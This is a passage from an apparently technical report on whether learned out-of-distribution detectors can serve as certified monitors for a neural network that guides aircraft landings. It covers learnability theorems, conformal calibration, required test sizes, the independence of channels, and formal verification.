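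To estimate how much error cannot be removed, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs, an advantage that real detectors lack. On a hard set of unfamiliar photographs, the classifier still had a more than 5% chance of ranking a random familiar image and a random unfamiliar one in the wrong order, even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate the two groups better.

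Detectors that rely on the network's confidence accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average, with the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar ones. The features that reveal one kind of unfamiliar image differ from those that reveal another. When Li and colleagues gave the Mahalanobis detector only the features that worked best on one set of unfamiliar images, it got better at detecting that set and worse at detecting others.

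One remedy is to add a class called "other" and train the network on some unfamiliar images with that label. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines. If the examples for a runway network were taxiways and motorways, the detector would cover things that resemble taxiways and motorways, so its coverage would still depend on a declared list of conditions, now in the form of training data.

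Modelling the familiar data directly has a different flaw, which Li and colleagues show with an example where each input is a single number instead of an image. Familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector with a perfect model of the familiar data rejects values far from 0 on either side. With a false alarm rate of 5% on familiar values, it catches 52% of the unfamiliar ones. A detector that rejects only large positive values catches 64% at the same false alarm rate. But if the unfamiliar values were around −2, the second detector would catch almost none of them, and the familiar data can't be used to tell which case applies.

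Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 paper, made this into a set of theorems. A learner sees only familiar data and chooses a detector $h$ from some family. In use, a share $\alpha$ of the inputs is unfamiliar, and the risk is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are the average losses on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the lowest risk in the family. It has to do so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

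If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can come from any combination of distributions, detection is not learnable for any family containing two or more different detectors. This is because the distributions can overlap. When the same input can come from either one, the best verdict depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and the training data contains no information about that.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable for ordinary fully connected networks unless the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images are finite in number, but there are too many of them for this exception to have practical value. In the finite case with one familiar class, the family of detectors must include practically every way of dividing the inputs into two groups, and a one-megapixel grey image with 256 levels can take about $10^{2{,}408{,}240}$ forms.

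They also show that, with a finite number of familiar distributions and bounded inputs, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can be nearly optimal on the familiar data and on all the unfamiliar data that might accompany it. They see this as support for detecting images that differ clearly in content and style, but they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought these results too pessimistic, given how well detectors do on benchmarks. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. They still found that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, and they disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues about when it is. In a simplified version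 of their argument, the familiar inputs are a vast set of numbers between 0 and 1, and the only unfamiliar input is one number outside that set. However many samples the learner has, a number it has not seen could be either a familiar one or the unfamiliar one. If a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs are unfamiliar, no learning rule can guarantee a risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every such case. When $\alpha$ is 1%, this bound is 0.0099, barely below the risk of 0.01 for a detector that accepts everything.

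Detection becomes learnable if the unfamiliar inputs keep at least a known distance $\tau$ from the familiar ones. The learner accepts an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example, which is the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues with $k=1$ and a threshold of $\tau$. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the data grows. However, the amount of data needed grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. Covering a cube of side 1 with balls of radius 0.1 takes at least 32 balls in two dimensions, about 190,000 in six and about 4 × 10²¹ in twenty. The applicant would also have to show that the gap exists, and a taxiway image may be closer in pixel distance to an image of one runway than that image is to one of another runway.

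Garov and Chaudhuri have similar results for data whose density varies smoothly. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) fairly interprets both sets of theorems as showing that detection is learnable only under restrictive conditions. The theorems concern worst cases, and detection may be easier on real images. For fault coverage, though, an applicant has to state which favourable condition holds and produce evidence for it. Even then, the theorems cover only the detection of unfamiliar inputs, so errors on familiar images would still go undetected.

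### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any score into a decision with a proven error rate. The team sets aside $n$ familiar images that played no part in training. For a new image $x$ with score $s(x)$, the detector computes

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

and flags the image if $p(x) \le \alpha$. The proof assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ images is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank, so the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. With 999 calibration images and $\alpha$ at 1%, the detector flags an image when fewer than ten calibration images score at least as high.

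Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), writing with certification in mind, point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* that the 1% is only an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. The true rate for any particular set could be higher or lower, and in this example it would usually lie between 0.5% and 1.7%. They confirmed the effect with 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 photographs of house numbers. A correction gives a stated confidence for the set the team actually has, but it lowers the usual benchmark score by one or two points out of 100. An aircraft type would fly with a detector calibrated on one set, so an applicant would want the correction.

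The landing system needs a very small $\alpha$, 8 × 10⁻⁷ per image. Since $p(x)$ can never be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, the detector could never flag anything with fewer than about 1.25 million calibration images. Images from the same approach are also too alike to be exchangeable with images from other approaches.

Calibrating on whole approaches avoids both problems. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this with robots, using complete successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms per run. If each approach counts once, with its highest score, 999 normal approaches are enough to limit false alarms to an average of one in 1,000 approaches. About 3,000 would support that limit at 95% confidence. A test campaign of that size is feasible, and the per-approach limit is probably the most useful thing conformal methods offer here. The guarantee would still not cover approaches to airports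 unlike those in the calibration set.

Conformal calibration does not limit missed detections. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states the false alarm guarantee only for normal observations. The proof holds for any score, however poor. If a detector took its score from a random number generator, conformal calibration would still hold its false alarms to 1% of normal images, but the detector would accept 99% of fogged images.

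A team that has examples of failures can calibrate the monitor on those instead. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, do this for a warning system, so that the probability of giving no warning in an unsafe situation is at most $\epsilon$. The method needs only about $1/\epsilon$ examples, and they tested it on a driver-warning system and a robot that grasps objects. It starts from a definition of danger, as fault coverage should. But it also needs examples that are exchangeable with future failures, and people use out-of-distribution detectors largely because they lack such examples.

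The guarantee is again an average, and failures may come in clusters. Luo and colleagues accept that it is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet than for a single driver who will rarely be in danger. An aircraft manufacturer is in the same position as the company.

### How many failures a test needs

Whatever the method, the team eventually has to test the finished detector on the network's errors. If the network gives dangerous guidance on one approach in 100,000, as assumed earlier, the detector may miss at most one dangerous error in 10,000 to meet the 10⁻⁹ limit for a catastrophic condition.

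If the true probability of a miss is $p$, the chance of seeing no miss in $n$ independent failures is $(1-p)^n$. The team can claim a lower probability than $p$ with 95% confidence once that chance is below 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate $p$ is at most $10^{-4}$, a test needs 29,956 failures, all of them caught. A single miss raises the number to about 47,400. Small tests therefore prove very little. Luo and colleagues give the example of a warning system that catches 30 dangerous situations out of 30, which a system with a true miss rate of 5% would do about 21% of the time.

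The failures have to be independent. If the cause is the same throughout each approach, 25 bad approaches at 1,200 images each give the team 25 cases, not 30,000. With that many, it can claim only a miss probability below about 11%. The filtered images in the runway experiment include roughly 13,750 network errors, but they all come from 79 runways and five filters.

The failures used to test the monitor must also be representative of those the network will have in service. A team that tested the image-property monitor on 30,000 errors under medium defocus blur would probably record no misses and claim a miss rate of one in 10,000. Under medium frosted blur, the same monitor misses 84% of errors. Real failures would be representative, but collecting enough of them would take three billion approaches, about 300 times what Rushby's fleet flies in its lifetime, so the team would again have to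 create failures artificially.

A monitored design splits the target failure rate into two rates that are modest enough to test. Multiplying them is valid only if the test failures occur in the same proportions as the real ones, and the team could learn those proportions only by watching the network fail in service. The design therefore replaces the million years of testing that Butler and Finelli calculated with an assumption about the test set. That assumption may be reasonable for a few well-understood causes, such as a dirty lens, but it is very hard to defend for inputs that nobody has thought of.

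Published detector scores are even weaker evidence. Researchers usually report the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one. This measure involves no threshold, so it gives no miss rate. It also depends heavily on the images. In the benchmark that Novello and colleagues re-evaluated, the Mahalanobis detector scored 90 out of 100 on one task and 63 on another. Guessing scores 50 on either task.

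Even a faultless test on 30,000 representative failures would not give the detector an assurance level, because an assurance level is an amount of work, not a failure rate. Fenn and colleagues write that there is no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components, so it is also doubtful that the test score gives a failure rate. The detector could also pass the whole test while containing the undefined division described earlier, if no test image triggered it. Reviews and robustness tests are meant to find that kind of error, but they would not find the frosted blur, because the code does what its low-level requirements specify.

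## Independence between the detector and the model it guards

The last section multiplied the network's error rate by the detector's miss rate. The product is right only if the miss rate holds on the images that this network gets wrong. A detector that fails on the same images as the network could do well in a large test and still give little protection in flight. The assurance credit therefore depends on independence. Engineers use that word for several properties, and a learned detector can have one without the others.

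### Requirements, development and survival

Experts from the aviation authorities of the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil met between February 2022 and April 2025 to agree on how to treat common mode errors. A common mode error is one mistake that affects several parts the safety assessment counts as independent. The meetings produced the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, which deals with development errors that could lead to catastrophic failure conditions.

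The detector's requirements should be independent of the network's. Engineers working to ARP4754B call this functional independence and achieve it by giving the two parts different jobs, so that a mistake in specifying one is unlikely to recur in the other. The Certification Management Team looks for different or simpler behaviour, fewer sensors, or another way of handling the signals. Rewording a requirement does not count. Some monitors are a second network that also finds the runway, and the system compares the two answers. The second network fails this condition, however different its design, because it has the same job as the one it guards, whereas an out-of-distribution detector has a different job.

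The detector's development should also be independent of the model's, so that developers do not build the same mistake into both. This protects only against mistakes in what the two do not share. If two computers run the same source code compiled by different compilers, an error in one compiler affects only one computer, but an error in the source code affects both.

The monitor rule of DO-178B and DO-178C also requires that the detector and the mechanism that acts on its result survive whatever disables the network. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005. A faulty computer could not deliver its commands to the fuel pumps, so the tanks feeding those engines ran dry while other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer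 ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and one still counted as healthy. Designers of the landing system could be tempted to reduce false alarms by ignoring the detector's flag whenever the network reports high confidence, which would repeat this mistake.

### Sharing features, data, a camera or a supplier

A detector that scores the network's own features has the weakest independence, because an error in training the layers that produce those features affects both the detector and the network. The authorities treat even a much looser connection as a concern. Their worked example of a flap system, offered as an illustration and not as policy, uses the same type of interface chip in the command and monitoring computers, so a design error in the chip could corrupt both. The shared chip is acceptable in the example because the flap position is sent with a check value that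 the receiving system verifies, whereas a list of network features has no such check.

Detectors that share the model's features also tend to fail when the model does. In the runway experiment, the strongest noise caused the network to make errors on most images, and the feature boxes that relied on the network caught only 6% of those errors.

Training data is harder to keep independent, because an out-of-distribution detector has to share it with the network it guards. A detector trained on other images would flag whatever differed from those images, which might include images that the network handles well. But the training images also stand in for requirements that nobody could write down, so sharing them undermines the independence of the requirements. If the images include approaches to closed runways labelled as normal, the network learns to mark closed runways and the detector learns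 to treat them as familiar, so the same data error makes both fail.

If the detector and the network share a camera, the worst failure may be a frozen image. The camera keeps delivering the last good image, the network marks an ordinary runway in it, and the detector accepts the result while the aircraft continues to descend. A counter on each frame would easily reveal the fault, but a detector that judges one image at a time would miss it. Fenn and colleagues describe a design in which the monitor has its own sensor and checks for conditions known to degrade the network, such as low light. They also report an objection from people who proposed a rival design. These critics expect the main system to have better perception equipment than the monitor, so they conclude that monitors should use the same inputs. The objection is reasonable for finding runways, but a light sensor can detect low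 light without finding the runway.

If the detector and the model share only a data supplier, they can have separate images, designs and training, and most of the conditions hold, but they still share the supplier's labelling rules. Some runways have a displaced threshold, a painted line beyond the start of the paving, and aircraft must not touch down before it. If the supplier's staff always mark the corners at the start of the paving, the network will place every such runway too close. An out-of-distribution detector would accept these images even if its own data came from elsewhere, because nothing about them looks unusual. A second runway network trained on another supplier's labels would disagree with the first and expose the error, even though it lacks functional independence.

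A shared pre-trained model is a less visible link between the detector and the model it guards. Developers often start from a network that somebody else trained on a large general dataset, then adjust it with their own images (fine-tuning). *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) separately defines the correlation between two models fine-tuned from one original, and notes that similar models may make similar errors on the same input. Two teams with different suppliers could still end up with models built on the same original.

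| Shared with the network | Independent requirements | Independent development | Survives what disables the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Partly: a different job, but the same data defines it | No | Not if the cause distorts the features |
| Training data | Partly, for the same reason | Code and design only | Yes for a software fault, no for a mistake in the data |
| Camera | Yes | Yes, apart from the camera's own software | Not if the image freezes |
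| Data supplier only | Mostly, apart from labelling rules | Mostly | Yes |

A detector that uses the network's features normally shares the data and the camera as well.

### Two channels that both fail sometimes

The failure probabilities of two parts cannot simply be multiplied, even when the parts share nothing obvious. Littlewood and Rushby review experiments in which separately developed programs failed together more often than independence would predict. The usual explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, whoever writes the program.

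For the landing system, let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that the network gives a dangerous position on approach $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ the probability that the detector would let a dangerous position through on that approach. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the averages over all approaches. The probability that both fail is then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

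The covariance is positive when the two find the same approaches hard. Suppose the network fails on one approach in 10,000 and the detector on one in 1,000, so the product is one in 10 million. Suppose also that one approach in 1,000 is hard, perhaps because of low sun on a wet runway, and that half of each part's failures happen on those approaches. The network then fails on 5% of the hard approaches and the detector on 50%. Both fail on

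$$0.001 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 2.5 \times 10^{-5}$$

of all approaches, which is 250 times the product. Expressed as a correlation between the two kinds of failure, this is only about 0.08.

The covariance can also be negative, if the detector tends to do well on the inputs where the network tends to fail. The joint failure rate is then lower than the product of the two separate rates, which is a sensible aim for a designer. But Littlewood and Rushby point out that the covariance is usually unknown and hard to estimate. Diversity helps on average, but there is very little evidence about how much it helps a particular system.

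### One channel that may be perfect

The way round this came from Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody wanted to claim that it was free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so it could conceivably have had no design faults.

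Littlewood and Rushby turn this into an argument about any pair of channels. Channel A is complex and fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability $p_A$. Channel B is simple and may be perfect, which Rushby defines as never having a safety failure however long it runs. $p_B$ is now the probability that channel B is imperfect.

1. The system fails only if A fails and B fails too, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So

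$$P(\text{system fails}) = P(\text{system fails} \mid A \text{ fails}, B \text{ imperfect}) \times P(A \text{ fails}, B \text{ imperfect}).$$

2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. The conditional probability becomes 1, which leaves

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails}, B \text{ imperfect}).$$

3. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about the whole program and does not change from one demand to the next. It therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied:

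$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

With $p_A$ at 1 in 10,000 and $p_B$ at 1 in 1,000, the system fails on at most one demand in 10 million. These are the same numbers as in the previous example, but here hard approaches cannot invalidate this bound, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

In this argument, B counts as perfect only if it is perfect with respect to the right safety property, not just its written requirements. A single failure during the final tests shows that B is imperfect, and the developers must then replace it. The probability $p_B$ is also hard to interpret, because a given program is either perfect or not. Littlewood and Rushby suggest treating the program as a random draw from all those that the same development process might have produced. In practice an assessor has to judge the value of $p_B$, and Littlewood and Rushby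 consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible.

The assessor's judgements about the two channels may also be linked. Somebody who sees A fail in testing may start to doubt the requirements that A and B have in common. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability $C$ that a common fault defeats both channels, which gives approximately

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + p_A\,p_B.$$

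They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for $C$. In the example above, that is much larger than the product, so the total is about 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁷. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, still treats the product bound as a special case for channels simple enough to be possibly perfect.

Another method does not assume that the judgements are independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below 1 in 1,000, the assessor can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10 million.

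For a function with a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby replace $C$ with a smaller term for mechanisms that the two share, such as sensors. They argue that a monitor derived directly from the safety assessment differs so much from the function that nothing else links them. This seems optimistic for a landing system with one camera. If the camera froze undetected on one approach in a million, the probability of that failure alone would be ten times the product in the example.

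In 2011, Rushby made a rough estimate of the probability that level A software is imperfect. Incidents suggest that recent aircraft software fails about once in 10⁷ hours, or more often. If system testing ensures that imperfect software fails less than once in 1,000 hours, the probability of imperfection at level A is about 1 in 10,000. Suppose a monitor with that probability of imperfection guarded a landing network that gives dangerous guidance on one approach in 100,000. It would reduce the rate to 10⁻⁹ per approach for the errors it checks, before allowing for shared mechanisms. A learned detector would have to catch 29,956 failures without a miss to support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

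### A detector with a known miss rate

A learned detector that misses 1% of dangerous errors is certainly imperfect, so $p_B$ is 1 and the bound is $p_A$. This is the same bound as with no detector, although a detector that catches 99% of dangerous errors is obviously useful.

Writing the 1% into the requirement does not rescue the argument, because a detector that complies can still fail, and the calculation needs another term:

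$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A\,\big[\,p_B + (1-p_B)\,m\,\big].$$

Here $p_B$ is the probability that the detector does not meet its specification, and $m$ is the probability that a detector that meets it misses an error on an approach where the network has failed. Because $m$ covers only those approaches, it depends on whether the detector and the network tend to fail on the same ones. In the example with the hard approaches, the detector failed on 25% of the approaches where the network had failed, but the specification would have listed its failure rate over all approaches, which was 0.1%.

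The same applies to false alarms. A simple monitor may be perfect in that it never raises a needless alarm, whereas a learned detector has a known false alarm rate and no other component compensates for it.

Simple monitors are not entirely free of this problem. In 1997 an Airbus A300 stalled several times, and a monitor flagged the data on one of its electronic links as faulty because it showed the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The check worked as specified, but it was in effect an out-of-distribution detector that treated an unfamiliar value as a wrong one. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that monitored properties vary in how well they indicate the real event, so engineers have to treat the indication as reliable to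 some degree rather than perfect.

The possibly-perfect argument therefore covers whether a monitor checks its property correctly, and the gap between the property and the hazard needs separate evidence. An engineer can describe that gap in a sentence when the property is a limit on descent angle, but with a learned score, most of the detector's errors lie in the gap.

### How often trained networks fail together

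All of this would matter less if separately trained networks failed almost independently. The large recent experiments on this question use language models. These are very different from the networks that process runway camera images, but they are useful here because many companies have trained them separately.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

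These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. They still matter for a monitor that compares two networks, as one design for reading runway signs does, because such a monitor misses an error exactly when both networks give the same wrong answer.

In one pair, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer, both models were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. They agreed even more often over the whole set, so each model's own error rate must also have been about 22%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 5% of the questions. A monitor that flagged disagreements between these two would have missed more than 99% of the errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the models. The pair is an extreme case, but an applicant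 who bought networks from two companies could have the same problem.

On the leaderboard with 71 models, the rate at which two models' errors agreed was about 2 percentage points higher if they came from the same company, and about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, the increases were 7 points for the same company, 8 for the same architecture, and 5 for higher accuracy. Using a different supplier therefore helps a little, but improving both networks tends to make their remaining errors more alike, probably because those errors are on questions that are hard for all models.

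*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Leaving out questions whose answers may have leaked into the models' training data made almost no difference. Some correlation is unavoidable because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, but this applies to people too.

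Language models learn from much the same text, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can choose its images, so the runway figures might be better. The results for the three monitors in the runway experiment are a little more encouraging. Used alone, they let through 77%, 80% and 80% of the network's errors. If their misses had been independent, about 49% of the errors would have got past all three, and 52% did. The monitors used different information, namely position sensors, overall image properties, and the network's features. However, two of them were hardly better than rejecting images at random, and random misses are independent of any other monitor's misses. The images also lacked the noise that disabled the network and the feature boxes together.

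### Measuring joint failures

A developer could reply that none of this requires independence. They could run the network and the detector together and count the approaches on which the network gives a dangerous position and the detector accepts it. The count reflects any correlation between the two, whatever its cause, so they would not have to assume anything about it.

For modest targets, testing the model and its monitor together gives the best available evidence of how often both fail. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, provided that the test cases occur as often as they do in real operation. About 30,000 landing approaches without a joint failure would support that figure at 95% confidence. At one approach per hour, a minor failure condition, limited to 10⁻³ per hour, would require 3,000 such approaches, and a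 catastrophic one, limited to 10⁻⁹ per hour, would require three billion.

To go lower, the team would have to test on harder approaches and scale the result, which is difficult. In the earlier example, if the team makes one test approach in ten a hard one, joint failures will be about ten times as common as the product of the two failure rates. In service, where only one approach in 1,000 is hard, the true factor is 250. A team that used its measured factor of ten would therefore underestimate the rate of joint failures in service by a factor of 25. If the test contained no hard approaches, the network and the detector would look independent.

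Regulators would not accept the figure alone for a catastrophic condition. The Certification Management Team wants applicants to include development errors in the safety analysis without assigning them numerical probabilities. Extensive testing can help justify a remaining weakness when further protection is impractical, but it cannot replace the protection. For large aeroplanes, then, a different sensor or a different kind of check would strengthen the certification application more than a larger test.

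For a hazardous condition, where the earlier design let the detector miss one dangerous error in 100, measurement has a better chance. The team can avoid having to know the mix of causes by setting a limit for each cause separately. If $m_k$ is the detector's miss rate on errors from cause $k$, and $w_u$ is the share of dangerous errors that come from causes nobody listed, then

$$m \le \max_k m_k + w_u,$$

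which assumes that the detector misses every error from an unlisted cause. The team could allow 0.5% for each term. It would then need 598 independent failures from each listed cause, all of them caught, to support the first term at 95% confidence. That is a large but feasible test programme, and the team could create most of those failures deliberately.

$w_u$ is the share of the network's dangerous errors in service that have unlisted causes, so the evidence for it has to come from real errors. Showing that the share is below 0.5% takes about 600 dangerous errors, all from listed causes. At one per 100,000 approaches, the network would need about 60 million approaches to make that many. The value of $w_u$ is therefore left to an assessor's judgement, like $C$ in the two-channel argument.

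## What mathematical proof can show about a learned detector

The miss rates discussed so far all depend on samples of images, which provide little information about images that nobody collected. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including untested ones. It can also connect trained parameters to a requirement without anyone having to explain individual weights. Proof is therefore the best technical case for a learned detector at a high assurance level.

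### What DO-333 accepts

DO-333, one of the supplements issued with DO-178C in 2011, covers formal methods, meaning mathematical analysis of software. It lets an applicant prove that software meets a requirement instead of running some of the tests, though some testing on the target computer remains necessary. The method must be sound, meaning that it may fail to reach an answer but must never report that a property holds when it does not. The applicant must also justify every assumption.

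An applicant who replaces tests with proofs also needs a substitute for structural coverage. This includes showing that the requirements are complete, meaning that they specify an output for every input condition. This is easy for the range monitor, because every descent angle is either inside its limits or outside them. A requirement to flag a list of conditions such as fog or a dirty lens does not specify an output for most possible images. Vidot and colleagues point out that formal methods already verify well-defined properties of learned models. An applicant could therefore prove individual properties of a learned detector, but would have trouble arguing that those properties are all it needs.

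### Bounding a score

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to prove something about a network. The calculation starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input value and carries both limits through the network. Suppose a detector's confidence that an input is familiar is

$$s = \max(0,\; x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5),$$

and the monitor flags the input if $s$ is below 0.5. The input is (0.2, 0.4), and each value may vary by 0.1, so $x_1$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. Since $x_2$ has a negative weight, the score is highest when $x_1$ is at its upper limit and $x_2$ at its lower limit:

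$$0.3 - 2(0.3) + 0.5 = 0.2, \qquad 0.1 - 2(0.5) + 0.5 = -0.4.$$

The maximum with zero turns −0.4 into 0, so the score stays between 0 and 0.2. The monitor therefore flags every one of the infinitely many inputs in that box. For a whole layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, the same step is

$$\overline{z} = \max(0,\; W_+\overline{x} + W_-\underline{x} + b), \qquad \underline{z} = \max(0,\; W_+\underline{x} + W_-\overline{x} + b),$$

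where $W_+$ keeps the positive weights, $W_-$ keeps the negative ones, and the bars mark upper and lower limits. This costs about as much as running the network twice.

The interval method's bounds can be too loose to be useful. The earlier two-neuron detector was meant to compute $\max(0, x_1-x_2) + \max(0, x_2-x_1)$ and to reject high scores. If both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, each neuron can reach 0.2, so the interval method gives an upper limit of 0.4. The true maximum is 0.2, because the two neurons are never both positive. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector accepts every such input, but the interval method cannot prove this.

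Stronger tools split the problem into cases. The second neuron is zero when the left half is brighter, and the first is zero when the right half is brighter. The upper limit is 0.2 in each case, which completes the proof. Given enough time, this search, called branch and bound, can settle such a property for any network built from these neurons. However, the number of cases can double with each neuron, so the search may take far too long.

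### Detectors trained to be provable

Another option is to train the network so that the bounds that are quick to compute are also tight. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, did this with image classifiers whose confidence also serves as a familiarity score. They used 50 million varied photographs as unfamiliar examples. Training penalised wrong answers on familiar images and the upper bound on the classifier's confidence over a small box around each unfamiliar photograph. For one classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the box allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hardly visible. Given a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the ten classes, the classifier's confidence provably stays below 22.7% everywhere in the box, compared with 10% for complete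 uncertainty.

Their classifier had to be fairly shallow, because interval bounds loosen as layers are added. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this limit by putting a separate five-layer network beside an ordinary deep classifier. The small network estimates the probability $d(x)$ that an image is familiar, and only this network needs a proof. With $K$ classes, the combined confidence in class $y$ is

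$$p(y \mid x) = p_{\text{class}}(y \mid x)\, d(x) + \tfrac{1}{K}\,(1 - d(x)) \;\le\; \tfrac{K-1}{K}\, d(x) + \tfrac{1}{K}.$$

If interval bounds show that $d$ stays below 0.1 throughout a box of inputs, then with ten classes the confidence stays below 0.19, whatever the large classifier outputs.

The table compares these detectors by the usual ranking score, on which random guessing gives 50. The guaranteed score allows each unfamiliar image to be changed to the worst point in its box.

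| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Source | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, provable design | Ranking score | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, photographs of objects | Bitterwolf and colleagues | 95.5% | 96.3% | 99.7 | 98.1 |
| Handwritten digits, letters | Bitterwolf and colleagues | 99.4% | 98.7% | 99.0 | 3.3 |
| Ten classes of photograph, other classes | Bitterwolf and colleagues | 90.1% | 90.1% | 85.6 | 42.3 |
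| Ten classes of photograph, house numbers | Meinke and colleagues | 95.01% | 94.99% | 98.3 | 53.3 |
| Animals, aircraft | Meinke and colleagues | 96.3% | 97.3% | 99.8 | 67.4 |

The boxes differ in size, from 0.3 for the digits to 0.01 for the last three rows, so the rows are only loosely comparable.

These designs lose almost no accuracy, but their guarantees are weak. The second separates photographs from house numbers almost perfectly in ordinary use, yet its guaranteed score is barely better than guessing. Meinke and colleagues also attacked their detector by searching each box for the worst image, and the scores they reached were within 1.4 points of the guaranteed ones. The weakness is therefore in the network itself, and better proof tools would not help much.

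Fault coverage requires a bound on missed detections at a fixed threshold. Meinke and colleagues looked for one at the usual threshold, which passes 95% of familiar images. They found that no method, including their own, gave a useful bound on how many altered unfamiliar images would also pass.

The architecture suits the certification limits described earlier. The small network learns from labelled examples and shares no layers with the classifier, so the two could be separate constituents. The combined confidence also provably falls towards complete uncertainty as an input moves ever further from zero in one direction. Pixel values only range from 0 to 1, though, so this guarantee is of little use for a camera.

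Both results are now several years old. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) extends certified detection to standard detectors by adding a diffusion model that removes noise from the image. In an aircraft, the diffusion model would be another learned component that needs assurance.

### Proof against false alarms

A detector that flags every image meets any requirement to flag certain images, so a team also needs a proof that the detector accepts normal ones. Activation-pattern monitors offer such a proof. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes the original version, which records which neurons in a layer are on or off for each correctly classified training image. In flight, it would accept an image if its pattern matched a recorded one or differed in only a few neurons.

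Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, found that monitors of activation patterns raised too many false alarms on a laboratory race track, where small changes in the light during the day altered the patterns. To reduce false alarms, Cheng uses interval bounds to compute the range of feature values that a training image could produce if its inputs varied by up to $\Delta$, and records that range instead of the values the image did produce.

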